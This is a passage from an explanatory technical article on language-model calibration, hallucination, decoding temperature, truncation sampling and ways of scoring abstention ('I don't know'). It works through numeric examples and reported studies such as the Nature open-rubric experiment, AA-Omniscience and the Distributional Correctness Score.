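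These theorems describe what happens after a model has seen unlimited data, so they don't predict any chatbot's error rate. They are relevant to calibration because a model whose text matches the source must be able to produce every fact in the source, including those it has never seen. This requirement of breadth explains why two quite different theories both imply that a model which avoids falsehoods has to leave some truths unsaid.

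### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models, which have had further training to make them behave as intended, should not hallucinate and therefore "should be poorly calibrated". Other researchers want to reduce hallucination by making models better calibrated. They can both be right, because they apply the word to different things:

- **Generated text.** The model produces each kind of statement about as often as the source does. The comparison is with what people write, and δ measures one aspect of it.
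- **Answer frequencies.** This is semantic calibration, which compares the model's sampled answers with the truth.
- **Stated confidence.** When the model says it is 70% sure, it is right about 70% of the time. The comparison is again with the truth, but the number comes from what the model says about its answer.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) likewise treats a model's self-reported numbers and its probabilities over language as different measurements.

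The birthday case shows how the three can differ. Suppose that 80% of questions concern people whose birthdays two models have both memorised, and 20% concern people who were not in their training data. The source always gives the date. For the unfamiliar people, the first model picks a date uniformly at random, and it reports certainty in every date it gives. The second model outputs "I don't know" for these people, and if someone suggests a date, it puts the chance that the date is right at 1 in 365.

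| | Guesses and claims certainty | Abstains when it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies that are false | About 20% | 0% |
| Generated text | Calibrated (δ = 0) | Miscalibrated (δ = 0.20) |
| Answer frequencies | Calibrated | Calibrated on the dates it gives |
| Stated confidence | Overconfident | Calibrated |

The abstaining model says "I don't know" in 20% of cases where the source would state a date, so its δ is 0.20. This exactly cancels the 20% singleton rate in the bound, which then permits an error rate of zero. The model's stated confidence is still perfectly accurate. A model can therefore fail to match the distribution of human text and still state its uncertainty accurately, which is what most people who ask for better calibration want.

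A model that abstains when it lacks the answer is poorly calibrated only relative to the pretraining text. A developer could write a second set of training examples in which the response is "I don't know" wherever this model lacks the answer. The model would be well calibrated to those examples, so it is not defective in general.

Evidence about one kind of calibration doesn't automatically apply to another. Kalai and Vempala point out that GPT-4 became less calibrated after further training, which fits their theory. But OpenAI measured this on multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their theorem is about a different kind of calibration, that of generated text. The result is at best indirect support for the theory, and users would have reason to regret the loss of calibration.

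A model can report well-calibrated confidence and still say false things. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, although every answer is a hallucination. A model that always answers correctly but reports 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet has the worst possible calibration error. They add that a low-confidence warning may not help users who ignore it, and that in many applications it would be better to withhold the answer.

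## What does decoding temperature change?

A developer can change how often a model gives each answer by changing the temperature, without retraining the model. Much of the evidence on calibration came from replies drawn at temperature 1, but many deployed systems use other values. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, reports that typical defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0. In July 2026, the settings file of Llama-3.1-8B specified 0.6, the documentation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs gave 1.0, and Mistral suggested 0.15 for its instruction-tuned models.

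To choose the next token, a language model first gives every token v in its vocabulary a score, z(v). The software then converts the scores into probabilities, using the temperature T:

P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens w. This is equivalent to raising each token's probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. If one token is twice as probable as another at temperature 1, it is four times as probable at 0.5 and only about 1.4 times as probable at 2. As T approaches zero, the most probable token takes all the probability, which gives greedy decoding.

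Suppose that each town in the running example is a single token, so that temperature acts directly on the answers, and that q equals p at temperature 1. Then:

| Temperature | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected accuracy | Two replies agree | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
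| 2 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Accuracy is highest at temperature 0, while the Brier score is highest at 1. A developer who chose the temperature by accuracy alone would pick the setting with the worst Brier score in the table. The agreement column shows that the distribution is overconfident below temperature 1, where two replies agree more often than one reply is right, and underconfident above 1, where they agree less often than that.

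The Brier score is best at temperature 1 only because the model's probabilities were already right there. If the model had given 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 1, with the same evidence, temperature 2 would have restored the correct 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. But no temperature can correct a wrong ranking of the answers. If the model gives C a higher probability than B at temperature 1, it will do so at every temperature above zero.

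### Why temperature zero hides uncertainty

At temperature zero, the model in the running example is wrong on 400 of the thousand questions, compared with 540 on average at temperature 1. It makes 140 fewer errors because it no longer samples answers that its own evidence ranks lower. The remaining 400 errors are due to missing information, which no decoding setting can supply.

Those 400 errors also become harder to notice, because the answers no longer vary. The success rate on each question is now either 0 or 1, so asking again can neither correct an error nor reveal it.

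In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three open models arithmetic problems and told them to reply with only the final number. With greedy decoding (temperature zero), which is perfectly consistent by design, the models answered only 5.8%, 11.7% and 30.4% of the problems correctly. At temperature 1, accuracy was almost the same for the two instruction-tuned models and fell from 5.8% to 3.8% for the base model. For the best of the three, temperature zero therefore barely reduced an error rate of about 70%, and it removed any variation that might have led a user to doubt the answers.

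### Tempering tokens is not tempering answers

Real answers usually have several wordings and take several tokens, so changing the temperature does not simply sharpen or flatten the distribution over answers. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer when its probability is split between wordings. If answer A has two wordings with probability 0.3 each and answer B has one with probability 0.4, greedy decoding gives B, although A's total probability is 0.6.

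Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces A's share from 0.60 to 0.53, and B becomes the more probable answer at temperatures below about 0.42. If A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, expected accuracy falls from 0.52 at temperature 1 to 0.40 at temperature zero. Raising the temperature instead favours the answer with more wordings, regardless of the evidence.

Greedy decoding can also miss the modal answer when every answer has only one wording. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.40 to a painter's birthplace being Siena, 0.33 to San Gimignano and 0.27 to San Miniato, and that "San" is a single token. The first token is "San" with probability 0.60, so greedy decoding picks it and then "Gimignano", although Siena is the most probable answer. At temperature 0.5, the model outputs Siena 31% of the time, down from 40% at temperature 1. If the software could apply the same temperature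 to whole answers instead of individual tokens, the figure would be 47%.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) explain in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that applying temperature to whole texts is intractable because it requires a sum over every possible text. Even if it were feasible, it would solve the problem with Siena but not the problem with wordings, since the two versions of A would still count as different texts. To find the modal answer, a developer can instead draw many replies at temperature 1, group them by meaning and take the most common answer. That would give A in the first example and Siena in the second.

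### Fitting a temperature to improve calibration

Instruction-tuned models are often overconfident, so a temperature above 1 might bring the frequency of each answer closer to its probability of being correct. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions from memory, and questions from SQuAD with a passage containing the answer.

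For each model and question set, they fitted a single temperature using about 60,000 questions with known answers. They then drew ten replies to each of 2,000 new questions, grouped them by meaning and tested how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. They measured confidence in seven ways, the simplest being the share of replies in the largest group. Of the 63 fitted temperatures, 58 were above 1, none was below 1, and the highest was 2.41.

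On the two sets that relied on memory, the fitted temperatures greatly reduced calibration error. With the share of replies as the confidence, Llama-3.1-8B had an error of 0.057 on Natural Questions, compared with at least 0.158 at the fixed temperatures of 0.5 and 1 that earlier studies had used. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the error fell to 0.155, from at least 0.319, but an average gap of about 15 points between confidence and accuracy is still large.

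On SQuAD, the models were right about 95% of the time and already well calibrated, and fitting a temperature did not help. Llama's mean squared error rose slightly, from 0.056 or less to 0.067. This may be another consequence of tempering tokens, because the best temperature for predicting the tokens of reference answers need not be the best one for whole answers. Lamb and colleagues also tried learning a separate temperature for each token position. This method matched the training text almost perfectly but calibrated the answers less well, and they suspect it adapted to punctuation and other filler.

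No single temperature suited every question set. When confidence was the share of replies that gave an answer, Llama needed a temperature of 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions. The other two models also needed a higher temperature on Natural Questions, where all three were less accurate. A developer whose users ask both familiar and obscure questions would have to choose a compromise temperature.

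These results are consistent with the finding that base models giving short answers are well calibrated at temperature 1. Instruction tuning had changed the distributions, and the higher temperature partly reversed that change.

### Why temperature has mixed effects on accuracy

In the running example, lowering the temperature always raises expected accuracy, because the most probable answer is also the one most often right. When the most probable answer is not the one most often right, lowering the temperature can reduce accuracy. Suppose someone asks a model about a person who does not appear in a document. In 40% of samples, its answer is that the person does not appear, and in the other 60% it gives the same invented detail. Greedy decoding will give the invented detail every time.

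Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on questions of both kinds. He generated the documents with a program from a database of invented facts, so he knew which facts they contained. Some questions asked about people or details absent from the documents, and he counted any specific answer to these as a fabrication. The documents filled 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, and the temperatures were 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.

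Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 (60%) of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. But in 48 (53%) of the 90, a higher temperature produced fewer fabrications. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase fabrication for most models.

The comparison is biased against temperature zero, however, because it sets zero against the best of three alternatives. If temperature made no difference, zero would have the lowest fabrication rate by chance in about a quarter of the combinations (22 or 23). It had the lowest rate in 42, nearly twice as many. The results show that temperature zero is not always best, but not that a typical higher temperature reduces fabrication.

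The differences between temperatures were also small. At the shortest document length, the best and worst temperatures for a model typically differed by about 2 percentage points in overall accuracy, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70. Even at temperature zero, one model had a fabrication rate of 24.0% on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type, so some of the apparent advantages of one temperature over another may be noise.

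Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) found a much larger effect in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. They tested five models on three sets of trivia and reading questions, without giving them the reading passages, and drew ten replies to each question at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, and some of the smaller models lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

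But they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature zero. Accuracy therefore started at 100% and could only fall, and the test left out questions that greedy decoding got wrong but sampling might have got right. The same selection would exaggerate the effect in the running example. It would keep only the 600 questions where A is true, and accuracy on those falls from 1.00 at temperature zero to 0.47 at temperature 2. Accuracy on the other 400 rises from 0 to 0.30, so over all thousand it falls only from 0.60 to 0.40.

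The selection makes more sense for Fastowski and colleagues' question of how firmly a model holds the facts it gets right. They recorded a "breaking temperature" for each fact, the lowest at which fewer than half of the ten replies were correct. Numbers tended to have higher breaking temperatures than people's names. The researchers suggest that this is because names take more tokens, which gives the model more chances to go wrong.

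### When the text itself breaks down

Longer replies give a model more chances to go wrong, and at high temperatures it may never reach an answer. La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models on school maths problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, asking them to reason in writing before answering. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10.

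At the higher temperature, the share of the six fragile models' replies that ran to the length limit or contained no usable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while wrong answers did not increase. Another language model read a sample of the replies and judged every cut-off reply from Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.3 to be degenerate text, but found those at 0.7 coherent but unfinished.

This breakdown differs from the gradual flattening in our table, and a small risk at each token is enough to cause it. If every token had a 0.1% chance of derailing the text, 19% of 212-token replies and 33% of 398-token replies would derail. Those are the median reply lengths for GSM8K and MMLU-Pro at temperature 0.7. In the experiment, only two models' scores fell sharply on GSM8K, the task with shorter replies. Fastowski and colleagues limited replies to five tokens, so their test could not show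 this kind of breakdown.

Training affects how sensitive a model is to temperature. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model but were trained differently afterwards, and Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro while Llama lost 38. The individual estimates are rough, because each task had only 50 questions and the MMLU-Pro ones were all about business. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and La Rosa switched off the reasoning mode in those that had one. But the largest loss also appeared on a second, more varied set of questions, and the collapse recurred when the models ran on different software.

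Very low temperatures can cause a breakdown too. When a model begins to repeat itself, the most probable next token may be the one that continues the repetition, and greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Roig found few endless loops with the shortest documents but many more with longer ones. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama-3.1-8B looped endlessly in 14% of its replies at temperature zero and 2% at temperature 1. With 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did so 48 times as often at temperature zero as at 1, though the rates were only 2.59% and 0.05%.

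These experiments suggest that temperature has a modest effect on accuracy within the usual range and a severe one when it makes the text degenerate. The temperature at which that happens depends on the model and the length of the reply. Twelve of the thirteen models La Rosa tested kept their accuracy at temperature 1. None of the experiments included the leading commercial models of late 2026, so their thresholds may differ.

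### Truncation sampling and entropy calibration

Developers can also prevent derailment by excluding improbable tokens before each draw, which is called truncation sampling. There are several versions:

- **Top-k** keeps the k most probable tokens.
- **Top-p** keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- **Min-p** keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest one.
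- **Top-nσ** keeps tokens whose scores are within n standard deviations of the highest score.

Applying top-p with a limit of 0.9 to the running example removes C and changes the probabilities to 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. Accuracy rises from 0.46 to 0.50, the Brier score falls from 0.46 to 0.44, and the log score falls to minus infinity because C is sometimes true. Truncation therefore involves the same tradeoff as a lower temperature, but the penalty is far larger under the log score than under the Brier score.

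Truncation seems to improve accuracy mainly when the temperature has already lowered it. La Rosa tested four versions of truncation on fragile models at temperature 1.3, and all four improved accuracy. The best version for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at temperature 0.7. For six models that kept their accuracy, the largest gain at temperatures 0.7 and 1 was 3.3 points, which could easily be chance.

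Cao and colleagues describe the downside of truncation in longer texts. They compare a model's entropy, which measures how spread out its own writing is, with its log loss on human writing (the log score with its sign reversed). A model is entropy-calibrated if the two are equal. In the running example, both are 0.90 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the entropy falls to 0.59 but the log loss rises to 1.02, so the model is more certain than its performance justifies.

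Long passages from base models showed the opposite error at temperature 1. Entropy matched log loss fairly well at first, then rose above it as the model continued from its own text. One explanation is that the model occasionally picks a rare token, has little training data on what follows it, and drifts further from normal writing. This helps explain why a base model can be well calibrated on short answers and still drift in a long reply. On encyclopedia articles and stories, the problem was nearly as severe in models with around 70 billion parameters as in much smaller ones.

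Lowering the temperature reduced entropy but raised log loss, and so did instruction tuning. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in theory avoid this tradeoff by predicting how much uncertainty each possible next token would lead to. Their method isn't practical because it would need a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

### Grading the model with its settings

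A model's accuracy and Brier score depend on its decoding settings, because those settings change the distribution of its answers. Testers should therefore grade the model with the settings its users will get. If a product runs at temperature 0.6, a test at temperature 1 measures a different distribution from the one users get, and a test at temperature 0 may miss errors that users see.

Settings other than temperature also matter. Top-p and min-p keep different tokens depending on whether the software truncates before or after applying the temperature, although in La Rosa's main tests the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at ordinary temperatures. The length limit can matter more. OLMo-3-7B reached it on 47% of its MMLU-Pro replies even at temperature 0.7, so its score there partly reflects how long its replies were allowed to be.

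A product may also combine several draws. In the running example, a system that draws many replies at temperature 1 and returns the most common one will almost always answer A. It will be right about 60% of the time, as with greedy decoding, but it can also convey its uncertainty by reporting that about 60% of the replies agreed. This requires more computation than drawing a single reply. A tester should grade that system on both the answer and the percentage it reports.

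When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can choose its decoding settings, so testers should report results across a range of temperatures, particularly when they want to know whether the model can ever produce something. For example, greedy decoding is a poor way to check whether a model has unlearned a piece of information, because the information may still appear when someone samples.

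## How should "I don't know" be scored?

Sometimes a model would do better not to answer. Designers of pattern-recognition systems faced this choice long ago. A machine that reads handwriting, for example, can reject an unclear letter instead of guessing. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits the optimal rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Under this rule, a system answers only when its probability of being right exceeds a threshold that depends on how serious errors are.

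Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns 0. An answer with probability c of being right then earns c − L(1 − c) on average, which is above zero when

c > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. It is 0.5 when a wrong answer loses 1 point, 0.75 when it loses 3 and 0.9 when it loses 9. With no penalty, as in ordinary right-or-wrong marking, the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining.

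A tester can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns these into 1, 0 and −L, so the best choice is the same under both schemes, but the average scores differ. With L at 1, the model that always answers A averages 0.20 on the penalty scale and 0.60 on the reward scale, while abstaining gets 0 and 0.50 respectively.

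### Which probability has to exceed the threshold?

In the running example, with L at 1, the model that always answers A earns 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.20 per question, so it should answer. A model that draws one answer from the distribution that matches the evidence earns 0.46 − 0.54 = −0.08, so it should abstain every time. Both models have the same evidence about the painter, so whether a model should abstain depends on how it chooses its answer as well as on what it knows.

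| Penalty L | Threshold t | Always A | One draw from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | −1.16 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −4.40 | 0 |

For any penalty between about 0.85 and 1.5, answering pays for the always-A model and loses points for the model that samples.

The sampling model could also decide whether to abstain after drawing a reply. Its chance of being right is 0.46 before the draw, but rises to 0.60 once it has drawn A, which is above the threshold of 0.5. If it answers when it draws A and abstains when it draws B or C, it averages 0.6 × 0.20 = +0.12. Sampling at temperature 0.5 without ever abstaining would earn about +0.06. Both scores are better than −0.08 but lower than the +0.20 from always giving the best guess. When a model loses points on a test with penalties, stopping it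 from sampling its less likely answers is a better remedy than making it abstain more, though a developer might conclude the opposite.

### Open rubrics

Few tests penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under WildBench's grading instructions, "I don't know" may score lower (3 or 4 out of 10) than a fair reply with factual errors (5 or 6).

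One proposal is to use an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the question itself, for example by telling the model that abstaining earns 75% credit. Under a closed rubric, the usual kind, the model has to infer how errors and abstentions will be scored. Students taking an exam normally know whether wrong answers lose marks, and they adjust how often they guess accordingly.

In *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues reported an experiment on whether each kind of rubric would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time. The method was a consistency check in which the model wrote two independent replies, then judged whether they were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first reply. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

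In the running example, two draws from the matched distribution agree 46% of the time, mostly on A. With this check, the system is right on 24% of questions and wrong on 22%, compared with 46% and 54% without it. The check almost halves the system's accuracy but raises its score at L = 1 from −0.08 to about +0.03. The always-A model always gives the same answer, so the check changes nothing, and the user still gets wrong answers to 40% of questions.

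The results were as follows, with the score before the check on the left of each arrow and the score after it on the right:

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
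| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

At L = 0, the closed-rubric score is plain accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of questions answered wrongly. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut that share from about 28% to 9% and lowered accuracy by ten points, so it withheld roughly 19 wrong answers for every 10 right ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see the loss and reject the check.

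Under open rubrics, the scores rose in every case. In the L = 0 column, however, the instructions ruled out abstaining, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two replies instead. The small gains in that column come from this choice between replies, so they are not evidence about abstention.

At L = 1, the check also helped under closed rubrics, and it helped three of the four models more there. A penalty in the marking is therefore enough to reward the check, even if the model isn't told about it. Stating the penalty also improved the models' own decisions. Without any check, GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22.

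Stating that there is no penalty for wrong answers also makes accuracy easier to compare. Under a closed rubric, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 20.8% and abstained on most of the rest. When the instructions asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini was right on 21.8% and o4-mini on 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy under the closed rubric was due to its abstentions.

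Without the check, all four leading models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, although the questions stated the threshold. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, which Kalai and colleagues describe as strong overconfidence. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

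Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is limited because users rarely state a threshold. Closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use. Someone who asks for the weight limit of a lift will not add that a wrong answer should be penalized nine times as much as a right one is rewarded. The model has to infer that an error there is worse than a made-up acronym. A model could do well on every open-rubric test and still guess freely when the user says nothing about errors.

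### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A model may abstain more because the prompt mentions abstention, without using the threshold the prompt gives. Moon separated these effects in twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 trivia questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the higher threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points, although it should have increased abstention.

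Some individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that answers a question when it needs to be 90% sure should also answer when it needs to be only 50% sure. For one model, 40% of the questions broke this pattern somewhere across five thresholds. (Moon notes that the stated threshold might itself change how confident a model is, and then the pattern would not have to hold.)

To test whether the models made little use of the threshold because they couldn't judge their own chance of being right, Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but they hardly used the threshold when they weren't given the probability.

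These findings don't directly apply to the leading models, which did respond to the threshold in the *Nature* experiment. But they show why a high abstention rate alone is poor evidence that a model has taken the stakes into account.

Testing at several thresholds gives more information than testing at one, because a single threshold only reveals which side of it a model's confidence falls on. Moon mentions a mathematical result that makes this precise: proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold scores. For the Brier score we can show this in a few lines. Multiply the penalty scores by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t and an abstention still earns 0. Suppose a model has confidence c in its answer and gives it at every threshold below c. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns

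cy − c²/2,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Twice this amount is y − (c − y)². The model's confidence affects only the squared error, (c − y)², which is the Brier score for a single probability written as a loss. In the running example, a model that answers A at thresholds up to 0.6 averages 0.18, while one that answers A at every threshold averages 0.10. A tester who varies the penalty widely enough can therefore grade a model's confidence without asking it for a number, provided the model follows the instructions.

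### What the "hallucination rate" divides by

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, publishes AA-Omniscience, a widely used test that does penalise errors. The launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, so L is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. At launch, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

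The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, whose name is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

The rate leaves out right answers and divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. A model that never abstains or gives partial answers has a rate of 100% if it makes even one mistake, so both models in the running example would score 100%.

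The lowest rate on the page was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model was wrong on about 22% of the questions. That is 22 of the 32 percentage points it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate must have been roughly 70%. It gave about three right answers for every wrong one, so the 70% is not the share of its answers that were false.

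The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, wrong on 20% and abstains on 20%, which gives a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answer to every question it abstained on, it is right on 80% and still wrong on 20%, but its rate rises to 100%.

Readers need both accuracy and the net score to see what a model does. Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on the page, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two figures imply that Gemini was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%.

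With the replies the models gave, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, and lower if it is larger. At L = 3, Gemini would get about 45 and Claude about 2. A quiz player and a pharmacist therefore need different rankings, because wrong answers do more harm in a pharmacy. The comparison also assumes that the replies stay the same whatever the penalty, but a model might abstain more if told that each error loses three points.

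### The Distributional Correctness Score

AA-Omniscience and the open-rubric tests score individual replies. In *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, Burns (2025) proposes grading the whole distribution, with "I don't know" as one of the options. Burns compares two models that each give a probability of 0.40 to C, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The first puts 0.59 on wrong answers and 0.01 on "I don't know", while the second puts 0.21 on wrong answers and 0.39 on "I don't know". Accuracy doesn't distinguish them, but the second model is much less likely to mislead anyone.

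The Brier score doesn't help here if we treat "I don't know" as another answer. It gives the first model 0.47 and the second 0.46, slightly favouring the model that produces more falsehoods. A model that always abstains would get −1, the same as one that is certain of a falsehood. This is because "I don't know" is never the true answer, so the Brier score counts any probability on it as a mistaken forecast.

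Burns's Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

DCS = (q(right) − L × q(wrong)) × (1 − q(abstain)),

where each q is the total probability of that type of reply. Burns normally sets L to 1. The first model gets (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19 and the second gets (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.12. Always abstaining scores 0, as it should.

The first bracket of the formula is the average mark a newly sampled answer would earn under an ordinary error penalty. At L = 1, this is −0.19 for the first model and +0.19 for the second, so a tester can already distinguish the models by marking sampled answers with a penalty. This fails only if the tester marks each model's most likely answer, which is C for both. The DCS adds the second bracket, which shrinks the score towards zero as abstention becomes more likely.

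We can use the running example to test whether the DCS is proper. Let i be the probability of abstaining, and let a be the model's accuracy when it answers. At L = 1 the expected score is

(1 − i)² × (2a − 1).

When the model never abstains, the distribution that matches the evidence scores −0.08 and the always-A model scores +0.20. The score is therefore improper, and it ranks the two models the same way as accuracy. For a given probability of abstaining, i, the score is linear in the answer probabilities, so the model scores highest by putting all its answering probability on A. Because A is right more than half the time, the best i is zero. If no answer had a probability above 0.5, the best strategy would be to abstain every time. A model that maximised the DCS would follow Chow's rule exactly, but its answers would show no spread to interpret.

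Burns accepts this and describes the DCS as "intentionally not a proper scoring rule". Burns argues that a factual question has one true answer, so it makes no sense to ask a model to report how often each option is correct. This repeats the objection about the painter's birthplace, and the same reply applies. The probabilities describe questions that look alike to the model. But Burns aims to reward trustworthy behaviour rather than calibrated probabilities, and an improper score may be reasonable for that purpose.

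Burns applied the DCS to six small models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model scored below zero. The best result was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad exam on which its accuracy was 0.678. Burns reads the negative scores as a sign of significant tendencies towards hallucination, but they could also come from flat distributions. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options and "I don't know" scores (0.2 − 0.6) × 0.8 = −0.32, even though it isn't confident in any answer. With two options, the same model scores 0. PIQA and Winogrande have two options, and all six models scored between −0.001 and 0.033 on them. The number of options may therefore explain much of the difference between benchmarks.

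### Abstention that is itself random

A model that samples its replies may answer a question on one occasion and abstain on the next. If it abstains with probability i and otherwise scores v points on average, its average score is (1 − i)v. This is highest at i = 0 when v is positive and at i = 1 when v is negative, so abstaining some of the time is never better than the better of always answering and always abstaining. If the always-A model abstains at random 30% of the time, its score at L = 1 falls from 0.20 to 0.14.

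Scoring one reply per question does not show whether a model abstains at random or always on the same questions. Suppose one model always answers the same half of the questions and abstains on the rest, while another has a 50% chance of abstaining on every question. If both are right whenever they answer, both average 0.5. Sampling a second reply to each question distinguishes them, because the consistent model abstains both times on 50% of the questions and the random one does so on 25%.

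The DCS also separates them, since it gives the consistent model 0.5 and the random one 0.25. But if both models are wrong whenever they answer, the consistent one gets −0.5 and the random one −0.25, so the DCS now favours random abstention. It is hard to see why erratic behaviour should count in favour of a bad model. (A tester who can only see replies can estimate the DCS from two independent draws, by marking the first and changing the mark to zero if the second is an abstention.)

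Random abstention offers little protection against a persistent user. A model asked for a birthday that does not appear in its training text might abstain 90% of the time and otherwise guess a date. A user who asks five times would then have a 41% chance of receiving at least one date, which would almost certainly be false. As we saw earlier, a model that imitates the writers of its training text can behave this way. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment is also random. In the running example, it would return A on 36% of attempts at the same question and "I don't know" on 54%.

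Abstention is useful if it falls on the questions a model would otherwise get wrong. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) checks this by comparing models trained with different error penalties. It counts a model as abstaining on a problem if at least half of its 16 replies abstain, then measures how often a model trained without a penalty, which almost never abstains, solves those problems. If abstention were random, that model would be right on them as often as on the whole test. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it solved a third of the problems on which the model trained with a penalty of L = 1 abstained. Answering them would have lost about a third of a point each on average, so abstaining was the better choice, though it withheld some right answers. The half-of-16 rule hides some randomness, since a model that abstains eight times counts the same as one that abstains every time.

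### Training a model to abstain, or filtering its answers

A developer can train the model to abstain, or leave it unchanged and add a component that shows or withholds each answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two approaches using the open model Qwen3-14B.

For the first approach, they trained four versions of the model by reinforcement learning. The prompt stated a threshold, t, and the reward was 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for "IDK". For one version, the prompts stated the same thresholds but the reward used a fixed penalty, to test whether matching the reward to the stated threshold mattered.

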